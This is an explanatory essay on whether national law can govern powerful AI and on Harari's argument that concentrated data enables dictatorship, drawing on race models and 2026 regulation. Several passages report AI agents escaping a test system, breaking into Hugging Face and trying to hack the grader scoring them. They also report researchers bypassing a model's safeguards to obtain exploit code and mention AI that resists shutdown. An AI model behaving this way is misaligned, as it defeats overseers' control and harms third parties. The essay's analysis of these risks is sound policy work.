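# Global versus national regulation of powerful AI, and the argument that centralised data collection enables dictatorship

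## What are the two claims, and where do they come from?

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote the worldwide bestseller *Sapiens*, made two claims about artificial intelligence (AI) and the data behind it in an interview that the American broadcaster CBS aired in October 2021. He said that no country can regulate AI at the national level, and that letting all data gather in one place is a recipe for dictatorship. The first claim belongs to an older argument about how far a state can govern a technology that crosses its borders, and the second to an older argument about what surveillance does to political freedom.

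In the transcript, CBS News' *Yuval Noah Harari on the power of data, artificial intelligence*, the two claims come up separately. Most of the conversation is about data. Harari told the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, that data is now worth much more than money, and that a "Silicon Curtain" divides the countries whose data flows to California from those whose data flows to Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing. He asked Cooper to picture somebody in Beijing or Washington, twenty years on, holding the entire personal history of every journalist, judge, politician and military officer. Whoever held it would have an unprecedented ability to manipulate them. He also granted that the same kind of data could produce the best health care in history, and so he proposed limits on its use instead of an end to its collection. There were three:

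1. Anyone who obtains a person's data should use it to help that person and not to manipulate them.
2. Whenever surveillance of individuals increases, surveillance of companies, governments and "the people at the top" should increase with it.
3. "Never allow all the data to be concentrated in one place."

Breaking the last rule, he said, is "the recipe for a dictatorship".

The claim about regulation came at the end. A month earlier, the United Nations had suggested a moratorium on AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, and advisers to President Biden were proposing a "bill of rights" against some of the new technologies. Harari said global cooperation was needed: "You cannot regulate the explosive power of artificial intelligence on a national level." He gave no argument for this on air, and he said he was warning about dangerous possibilities, not predicting what will happen.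 To find his reasons, we have to look at what he wrote and said before and afterwards.

### The argument before and after 2021

Harari (2018) had made the claim about data three years earlier in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for *The Atlantic* adapted from his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. He treated democracy and dictatorship as rival systems for processing information and suggested that AI could give the centralised one the advantage. He thought nationalising data would curb the big corporations, but he was wary of it because history gave him little faith in overly powerful governments. He advised preventing too much data from being concentrated in too few hands, and finding ways to keep dispersed data processing more efficient than centralised processing. This version is more careful than the one on CBS, because nobody holds *all* the data about a population and a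 rule against doing so would forbid very little. It leaves open the harder question of how much is too much.

In *Humanity is on 'the highway to digital dictatorship', says Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview for the *New Zealand Listener* that autumn, Harari told Andrew Anthony (2018) that an agreement against autonomous weapons was a task for global cooperation, while laws on the ownership and use of data were a task for individual governments. He also said that people could make choices about their own phones.

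The pandemic made the worry about surveillance more concrete. Harari (2020), in *the world after coronavirus*, pointed out that the KGB, the Soviet security service, could neither follow 240 million citizens around the clock nor process all the information that would have produced, whereas governments now have sensors and algorithms for both tasks. Early in 2021, in another essay for the *Financial Times*, Harari offered "three basic rules" against digital dictatorship. The first was that data should be used to help people, which he illustrated with his own doctor, who knows many private things about him and should not sell them to a company or a political party. He had therefore worked out the CBS rules before the broadcast. A few months after it, he still saw preventing the concentration of data as a task for national governments. The Week (2022), an Indian magazine, reported him saying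 that every country should prevent any such concentration, because a country that fails to do so may become a "data colony" of another.

From 2024 onwards, the colonial theme became dominant. In an interview with the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2024), Harari warned that a very small number of countries were leading in AI and that this could repeat the Industrial Revolution, when a few early industrialisers pulled ahead of everybody else. He gave the fullest version of the argument in Lisbon in July 2026, in CNN Portugal's *Yuval Harari* (2026). He said that Rome's main asset was land, which it could not move to Italy, so a good deal of power stayed in the provinces. Britain could not bring its oil fields, rubber plantations and cotton fields home either. But when power comes from information and code, all of it could theoretically be put in one or two places.

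Harari extended the argument in a talk, *The next 50 years* (2026). He said that a Roman merchant who sold a steel sword to the Goths lost control of it, whereas a country that exports AI from its own data centres keeps control because it can switch the service off. He called this a "kill switch in the imperial hub". His example was Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine's forces have relied on and that, he said, has at times restricted their access. Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), an account of his podcast conversation with the British former politician Rory Stewart, reports that he applied the point to Britain. He said it could accept dependence on the United States, spend something like £500 billion on its own AI, or share the cost with Europe. He also said that regulation is not enough if a country has no AI capacity of its own.

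This is a different argument from the one about dictatorship. In 2018 Harari worried about citizens whose own government, or a company, knew too much about them. By 2026 he was at least as worried about countries that depend on somebody else's machines. A country could become dependent in this way even if no foreign official read its citizens' files.

Harari has also reversed himself on what AI is. In the *Atlantic* essay he called it a tool and a weapon, and advised readers to fear it because it would probably always obey its human masters. In 2026 he told CNN Portugal that AI systems are agents that can make decisions and come up with ideas, and that they are increasingly likely to escape human control. His view changed partly because AI did. In 2021 most people met AI as software that ranked posts, recommended films or scored loan applications. The systems of 2026 can take a goal, work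 out the steps and carry on for hours without a person directing each step. Policy debate has therefore moved from the data that companies gather about people to the computing power and trained models behind these systems. Harari's emphasis has also moved away from data. In 2018 he expected it to eclipse land and machinery as the most important asset, but he names trust instead in an interview with *The Economist*, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*.

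The change affects both claims. If AI only ever obeys, the danger comes from whoever gives the orders, and domestic law on data and surveillance does much to reduce it. But if AI can escape its makers' control, a failure in one country may harm people in another who had no say in the first country's rules. Concentrated data also becomes more dangerous. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Philosophy Now's review of his book on the history of information networks, notes that dispersed information also makes it harder for an AI to gain pervasive control.

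On regulation, Harari comes closest to a worked example in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein and Harari, 2026), a conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein. He wants a law that denies AI systems legal personhood, the status that allows a company to open a bank account or to sue. But he points out that another country, such as Qatar, which has money, energy and few citizens, could grant it, and companies with no human beings in them could then trade all over the world from there. He leaves open what a country with a ban could do about them, but the example shows the sort of case he has in mind, where a foreign government can undercut a national rule that is sound at home.

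He still sees a use for national law. In October 2026 he told Czech Television, in ČT24's *„Jsme krávy budoucnosti,“ míní historik Harari. Varuje před AI migranty*, that governments can still require more spending on safety, forbid AI to pose as a human, and stop AI from developing its own successors without human oversight. He added that Europe has great strength when it acts together. He has also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), an appeal for governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. His "cannot" in the 2021 interview is therefore best read as a claim that national rules are insufficient rather than useless.

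### What the terms mean

*Regulation* here means legally enforceable rules about who may build, sell or use an AI system and on what conditions, together with an authority that can check compliance and punish breaches. It excludes companies' published promises and declarations that governments sign without taking on legal duties. A *binding agreement* is a treaty or other accord that creates legal duties between states.

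*Powerful AI*, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, whose misuse or failure could do large-scale harm. The category changes as the technology improves. It excludes many other systems, such as programs that match faces to identity photographs, though a police state may find these very useful. A treaty that covered only the most capable systems could therefore leave out most surveillance technology.

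Such a system consists of a *model*, a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the system performs well. Training and running a model takes computing power, or *compute*, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute comes from chips that sit in buildings and draw electricity, so an inspector can look for them. Data is harder to find because, as Harari observed in 2018, it is everywhere and nowhere, and anyone can copy it as often as they like.

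An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it. Open weights matter to both of Harari's claims because they spread power out but also make it harder to govern. A country that runs such a model on its own machines need not fear a foreign kill switch. Stewart suggested roughly this to Harari as a way out for Europe, using open models, European data and infrastructure under European control. According to Infobae, Harari thought it feasible, though he said it would lean more towards China. But neither the developer nor a regulator can recall other people's copies of the model.

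*Dictatorship* needs a more careful definition, because Harari's would settle the question in advance. In a TED talk that The Singju Post transcribed, he says that dictatorship now *means* too much data in the hands of the government or a small elite. Concentrated data would then bring dictatorship by definition, and no evidence could count for or against the claim. In the ordinary political sense, dictatorship is rule by a person or small group whom courts, legislatures and elections cannot check or remove. With this definition, evidence can help show whether concentrated data helps anyone gain or keep that position. Even a democracy can engage in some *authoritarian practices*, meaning actions that escape accountability, such as secret mass surveillance or the punishment of dissent, without becoming a dictatorship.

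*Data concentration* means one government or company controlling many kinds of personal records about many people. "One place" in Harari's rule is best read as one controller, so an agency that stores its files in forty data centres has still concentrated them if one official can search them all.

### Three claims that can come apart

With the terms fixed, the 2021 interview yields three propositions:

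- National rules are insufficient to govern powerful AI.
- Data concentration makes dictatorship easier.
- Global cooperation is the remedy for both problems.

Harari plainly asserted the first two propositions, if "recipe" means that concentration helps a would-be dictator, not that it guarantees him success. The proposition about cooperation is partly an inference. He called for cooperation when discussing AI's explosive power, and on CBS he did not say who should enforce the three data rules. A listener who hears both subjects in one short broadcast may well connect them, but in his 2018 and 2022 remarks Harari left data largely to national governments.

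The propositions are logically independent, and people with ordinary views can hold one without the others. For example, someone may mainly fear that a terrorist group will use a foreign model to design a biological weapon. She has good reason to think that her own country's rules are insufficient. But she may also believe that protecting a democracy depends on honest elections and independent courts, not on where data is stored, and she may expect no help from a treaty that the leading AI powers would refuse to sign. She might instead favour better defences at home or an alliance of friendly states.

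A privacy lawyer might hold the reverse. He thinks that a government with every citizen's tax, health and travel records in one searchable system is dangerous, and that a parliament can forbid such a system by statute without any foreign government's agreement. He may be equally confident that national law can govern AI, provided that legislators write it and regulators have the staff to enforce it.

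Some people may favour global cooperation for other reasons. A trade official might consider national law adequate and the talk of dictatorship overblown, but still prefer one set of rules on AI and personal data because companies would find it cheaper to follow than a hundred different ones. Others may agree that national law is inadequate and that centralised data collection enables dictatorship, yet doubt that global cooperation is the solution. The shortcomings of national action don't show that states can agree on anything better, or that they would keep to it if they did.

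Global regulation may even add to the concentration of information and control that Harari warned against. A body that enforced limits on powerful AI worldwide would have to know who owns large stocks of chips, what they are training and perhaps who is using the results, and it would need some power to stop a project. In principle, an inspectorate could keep a register of data centres without keeping a file on every judge and journalist. But this is a weaker answer to Harari's later worry about empires, since a body able to cut a country off from advanced AI would have a kill switch of its own, whatever it knew about private citizens.

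Harari also sees danger in leaving power dispersed among rival states. The Week's *'India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans'* (2025) quotes a passage from *Nexus* in which he imagines a world split among a dozen digital empires and expects the danger of armed conflict to grow the more they compete.

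## Why might one country be unable to govern powerful AI alone?

People give four reasons for doubting that one country can govern powerful AI alone. The first, which worries Harari, is competition between rival powers. The second is that much of the harm may fall on foreigners, whom a government has little incentive to protect. Third, developers can move abroad, and copies of their models can spread. Fourth, a single careless country could cause a disaster. These arguments lead to different conclusions, and some apply much more strongly to small countries than to the United States or China.

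### Harm that crosses borders

In July 2026, AI models escaped from a closed test system at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share code. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) describes the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But the victim was another company, and agents with an internet connection could have reached one in another country just as easily.

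A government that considers only its own citizens' interests will discount harm that also falls on other countries. Suppose a safety measure costs a country $5 billion and prevents $20 billion of expected harm worldwide. (Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster counts as $20 billion.) The world would gain $15 billion overall. But a country that bears 10% of the harm saves itself only $2 billion, so it won't adopt the measure. A country breaks even if it bears 25% of the harm. One that bears 30% saves itself $6 billion, so it adopts the measure, and other countries benefit without paying.

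Even the country that bears 30% of the harm will do too little. Suppose a further measure costs another $5 billion and prevents another $10 billion of harm worldwide. The world would gain, but this country would save only $3 billion, so it stops after the first measure. The argument therefore shows that countries acting alone will spend too little on safety, not that they can't regulate at all.

The remedy does not necessarily have to be global. If two countries each bear 15% of the harm, neither would pay $5 billion by itself for the first measure, because that country would save only $3 billion. If they split the bill, each pays $2.5 billion and saves $3 billion. Cooperation gets harder as the group grows, because each member gets less back from its own restraint while the temptation to leave the work to others stays the same. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper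 on why coordination fails, traces this point to the economist Thomas Schelling.

Higher stakes weaken the argument further. A selfish government cares about the amount it stands to lose, not its share of the total, so a country that bears 10% of the harm will pay the $5 billion once the measure prevents more than $50 billion of harm worldwide. A disaster that killed everyone would kill all of that country's citizens, however small a share of the world's population they were. A government that believed in such a risk would have ample selfish reason to act, provided that its own action would reduce the risk, which it may not do if a rival will build the same system anyway.

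### Racing

Strict rules may also weaken a country's position relative to a rival. Two simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, illustrate this problem. In both, states A and B each choose strict or lax rules for their AI developers. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each state most wants to be the only lax one, because it can then get ahead while its rival holds back:

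| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. So A does better with lax rules whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both being strict. Promises don't solve this, since each state would want to break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own. Enforcement is needed to change the payoffs. For example, a 2-point penalty on any lax state would reduce A's payoff from being lax to 2 if B is strict and 0 if B is lax, so strict rules would be the better choice in both cases.

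In the *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, the top two outcomes change places. Each state now likes joint restraint best:

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A lax** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best to match whatever B does. Two states that trust each other can adopt and keep strict rules without the threat of punishment. Without that trust, they will race even though neither wants to. If we treat the numbers as measuring how much each outcome matters, A should be strict whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to be strict. A needs only assurance that B is holding back, which could come from inspections, shared information or other evidence.

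States can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose they play every year, and each will be lax forever if the other cheats once. Cheating then gains a state 1 point that year but loses it 1 point in every later year, so it isn't worthwhile as long as the state values each year at least half as much as the year before. But this works only if each state can see what the other is doing and neither expects a final round. A state that thinks one victory will decide the contest permanently has little reason to fear later retaliation.

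Dasdan thinks AI is a prisoner's dilemma that is harder to escape than the nuclear arms race. His evidence includes the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. But countries already at war have far less to gain from mutual restraint than countries at peace. He also assumes that a country does better with lax rules whatever its rival does, which someone who sees AI as a stag hunt would deny.

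Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model to work out when that condition holds. Two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains, and each chooses to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, with ruinous results for both states. A winner that paused has none. The cost of losing control is relative to the benefit of a safe win, so a cost of 2 means that disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

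| Conditions | Cost above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes most, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between the two thresholds, they are in a stag hunt. Above the higher threshold, each pauses even without an agreement. The same two states could therefore move from one game to another if their leaders began to take the danger more seriously or to think second place would be tolerable.

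The model probably makes pausing look too attractive. In the model, a state that pauses can still win later, and the danger is gone by then, whereas real safety research might leave much of it. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single actor that chooses once, and they expect more players would leave less room for a pause. But the model shows that selfishness alone doesn't make a race inevitable.

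*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a less hopeful result when each side believes its own safety work is better than its rival's. The advantage of building first over letting the rival do so is *pV − I + D(p − q)*, where *V* is the value of the prize, *I* is the cost of the investment, *D* is the damage from a disaster, *p* is the chance that one's own AI turns out safe and *q* is the chance that the rival's does. If a state gives its own AI a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 80%, and a disaster would do 100 units of damage, the last term adds 10 to the advantage of building first, and it would add more if the disaster were worse.

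In this model, fear of disaster makes states hurry, while in the model by Roussel and colleagues it makes them pause. This difference comes from what states believe about each other's AI. Fear favours restraint if a state thinks its own AI would be as dangerous as its rival's, but haste if it thinks that somebody will build the system anyway and that its own version would be safer. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei combines elements of both positions by calling for slower development but rejecting a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

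### What the slowdown calls of 2026 show about the race

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, he worried that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed that the industry should slow down. According to AFP, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for the US government to help pace the automation of AI development.

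President Trump refused the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted the need for some regulation without saying what it should be, and said that "negative forces", which he didn't name, were raising fears of things that won't happen (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). David Sacks, who designed the administration's light-touch approach to AI, told the companies to go ahead and slow down but to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, according to the Greek report *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ* (Reporter.gr).

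Sacks had a point, since a company can hold back alone, and Anthropic later did so to some extent. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company also barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety, while Amodei asked Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on everyone. We would expect this difference in waiting periods from a company that wants restraint but fears being alone in it, but also from one that wants to sound more cautious than it is, so we can't tell from the September statements which game the companies are in.

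The race among American companies is a poor argument for global regulation, because the US government could end it by imposing the same rules on all of them. It isn't clear whether antitrust enforcers would let the companies voluntarily agree on a slower pace, as The Business Times noted in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, but Congress could give them an exemption. Only the race with foreign developers is beyond the reach of American law. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That is how long the United States could work on safety on its own before losing its lead, and it is considerably longer than the six weeks Anthropic has taken.

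Trump's refusal to slow AI down may be a worse problem than the prisoner's dilemma it is often taken for. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer joint restraint to a race, so a treaty with penalties could give them what they want. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary and expects to win has no reason to want joint restraint, however good the enforcement. When Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with technology companies at the end of September, he said there would probably be no second place, as IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. His words are evidence that the American government is unwilling to slow AI down, not that it is unable to. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also found Congress divided and inactive, and thought major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

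Chinese distrust is a separate obstacle. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he supports restricting its access to advanced chips. The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

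The model by Roussel and colleagues helps explain why a country that is behind might react this way. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low and the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its own chance from 10% to about 33% by racing. The laggard will pause too only if it thinks a disaster would be at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the two were level, that threshold would be 1.6 times. The leader does best to pause, even if the laggard races, once it thinks a disaster would be about as bad as a safe win would be good. A wider lead therefore makes pausing more attractive to the leader and less attractive to the laggard. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies the model to Amodei's plan and concludes that China is more likely to slow down if it comes to fear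 a catastrophe than if it has fewer chips.

The US and Chinese governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Even modest assurance like this can help in a stag hunt, where each side will cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will too. It would change very little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

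### Moving abroad and copying models

A company that dislikes a country's rules may threaten to leave, and legislators may weaken the rules even if no company moves. The same argument is made about taxation, and it underlies Harari's example of a country that grants AI legal personhood after others have refused. But there is little evidence that AI developers would leave. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, mentions only in passing that researchers could escape monitoring by moving to uncooperative states.

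An AI company leaving a country could move its researchers more easily than the chips that train the most capable models. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and that the majority of AI chips are in the United States. A company that left would have to find somewhere else with enough chips and electricity. It would probably still want to sell to customers in the country it had left, and that country could make following its rules a condition of selling there. Relocation is therefore a more serious threat to a small country with few chips and few customers than to the United States.

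Copying is harder for one country to control. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but the finished model can run on only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, a government can still punish its own residents for using the model, but it cannot control copies abroad.

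Keeping the weights secret reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Developers save many copies during training, on many chips, and thieves may steal one. Even a developer that deleted a dangerous model would struggle to prove to a foreign government that no copies remained, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. National law therefore has the most power before a model exists, some while the developer keeps the weights secret, and very little after the developer publishes them.

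A national ban on releasing model weights also can't keep a capability out of circulation permanently if a developer in another country releases a comparable model. If Chinese models are six to twelve months behind American ones and a Chinese developer releases its weights, an American ban will have delayed public access by about that long. The delay may still be useful, since companies can use it to repair vulnerable software and governments can use it to prepare for misuse.

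Barnett's main concern is that governments may decide to restrain AI only after they have lost the ability to do it. He identifies 15 developments that could bring this about, in four groups:

- Governments lose track of AI chips, or can't trust the methods for monitoring them.
- Limits on training stop working, for instance because developers learn to train a dangerous model across many small clusters, or with much less compute.
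- Somebody builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Restraint becomes politically impossible, perhaps because society depends on AI or because rival states refuse inspections.

Barnett classes five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse, including the development or release of a dangerous model and continued progress in making training more efficient. He thinks states could reverse four, including their refusal to accept inspections. Even temporary political opposition today might therefore do permanent damage, because the technology could spread too far in the meantime. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early.

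That conclusion suits people who already believe that AI may be catastrophic. A government that accepts a lower level of safety can manage with less control, and Barnett himself says that his measures are less useful to such a government. His argument also doesn't simply favour global over national regulation. A treaty signed after a dangerous model had spread would face the same trouble with hidden copies as a national law. And a single government can begin several of the steps he recommends without waiting for a treaty, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their systems can do.

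### The weakest link

Even if most countries regulate well, one that doesn't may be enough for a disaster. Suppose 20 countries each have an independent 2% chance per year of letting a catastrophic model loose. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 33%. If one country reduces its risk to zero, the total falls only to about 32%. But if just two countries can build such a model, the total is about 4%, and either can halve it by acting alone. The case that one country can't govern powerful AI alone is therefore stronger when more countries can cause the disaster.

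Barnett is right that some dangerous AI systems would threaten the whole world, whichever jurisdiction they were developed in. If a published model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it would hardly matter which country had allowed its publication. The same goes for a model that can acquire computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a report from RAND, an American research institute, that considers countermeasures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet, and he warns that even these might fail.

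Other risks come only from the leading developers. An AI that could build a more capable successor with no human involvement would probably appear first at a company with the most compute and the best existing models. A country whose developers are years behind adds very little to this risk, however lax its laws. Barnett regards the United States and China as the main actors in AI for now, and he thinks an agreement between them, with each bringing in its allies, could plausibly be the basis for restraint. Such an agreement would need far fewer willing governments than a worldwide ban on publishing dangerous models.

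The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of the risks from leading developers. The agents came from OpenAI, one of the most advanced AI companies in the world, during its own tests, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American law could have required OpenAI to isolate its tests better. A strict law in Portugal or Kenya would have had no effect on those tests, although either country could have suffered the consequences. Harari's claim that national regulation is insufficient is therefore plainly right about this kind of accident for most of the world, but much more doubtful for the United States.

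American law will eventually lose this advantage as developers elsewhere catch up and pose the same risk. Amodei feared in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is also right about how far behind Chinese developers are, they could have equally capable agents six to twelve months after that. Other countries would follow later, or sooner if somebody published the weights. A strict American law could prevent the earliest accidents of this kind, but it would reduce the total risk less and less as more countries became able to cause them.

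A country can also protect itself against AI that others have built badly or use maliciously, and Amodei expects AI itself to be among the best tools for doing so. A government can do a lot to defend against cyberattacks at home by getting hospitals, banks and power companies to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers can exploit them. It can stockpile vaccines and protective equipment against an engineered virus, but it will depend more on other countries to detect an outbreak early. It is much less clear what any country could do on its own about an AI that had already spread beyond anyone's control.

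## How much can national and regional law achieve?

The strongest argument for national law is that very few companies can build powerful AI, and all of them have staff, customers and suppliers in particular countries. A government can therefore influence them without global authority, by regulating developers within its borders, setting conditions for selling to its citizens, or restricting the supply of chips. Governments did all three in 2026, with mixed results.

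### Jurisdiction over developers

A government has the most power over companies on its own territory. It can demand documents, send inspectors and impose fines, and if a company refuses to comply, a court can seize its assets. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are all American, and so is Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The United States can therefore regulate most of the world's leading developers without any other state's agreement.

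In June 2026 the US government used this power in a way that affected users worldwide. Three days after Anthropic released two versions of one model, the government ordered it to stop any foreign national from using either, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Export law can treat giving them access to controlled technology as a "deemed export", and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that Anthropic's customers might have to control their own foreign employees' access too.

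Washington's order didn't cover American citizens, but Anthropic suspended access to the models for everybody because it couldn't check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter to block the technique that had worried officials. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

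One government took a model away from users everywhere within hours, without a treaty or a new statute, which is good evidence against a literal reading of Harari's "cannot". It is also a clear example of the kill switch that Harari has warned other countries about. A bank in Lisbon that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it because of a disagreement between the US government and a company in San Francisco, and Portuguese law could not have restored it.

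But the order was a poor model for regulation. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including some that its competitors were free to keep selling. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, though it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment for the company's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Without published criteria, outsiders can't easily tell whether such an order is meant to protect the public or punish a company.

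### The main rules in December 2026

The European Union, two American states and China have adopted more predictable rules, and the White House has obtained voluntary promises. The details of the EU, state and Chinese rules below come from the laws themselves:

| Measure | Who must comply | What they must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers that put these models on the EU market | Keep technical documents, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
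| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | All of the above, plus test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents | The same |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety information, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
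| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee | None |
| China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | Control content and, for services that could sway public opinion, pass a security assessment | Warnings, orders to correct faults and suspension of the service |

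The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a rough proxy for capability. If 10,000 chips each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach it in about 29 days. They would need about 290 days to reach the American threshold, which is ten times higher. Regulators can apply such a test before anyone knows what a model can do, but as training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models below the threshold. The AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, meaning a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, and lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model poses no such risk.

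The state laws mainly require disclosure. They make it harder for a company to hide an accident or abandon its published safety plan, but they don't set a safety standard that a model must meet before its developer may train or release it.

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general law over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. He also claims that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

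Bonta wants each of two OpenAI entities to pay $2,500 per violation. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count them differently. The other remedies could matter much more. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

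The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. A Californian judge could order safer tests, which would benefit Australians even though they had no say in the decision. National law can thus protect foreigners when the developer's home government chooses to enforce it.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as saying that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". If that argument succeeds, a developer might face a lawsuit for breaking a voluntary safety commitment.

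### Washington against the states

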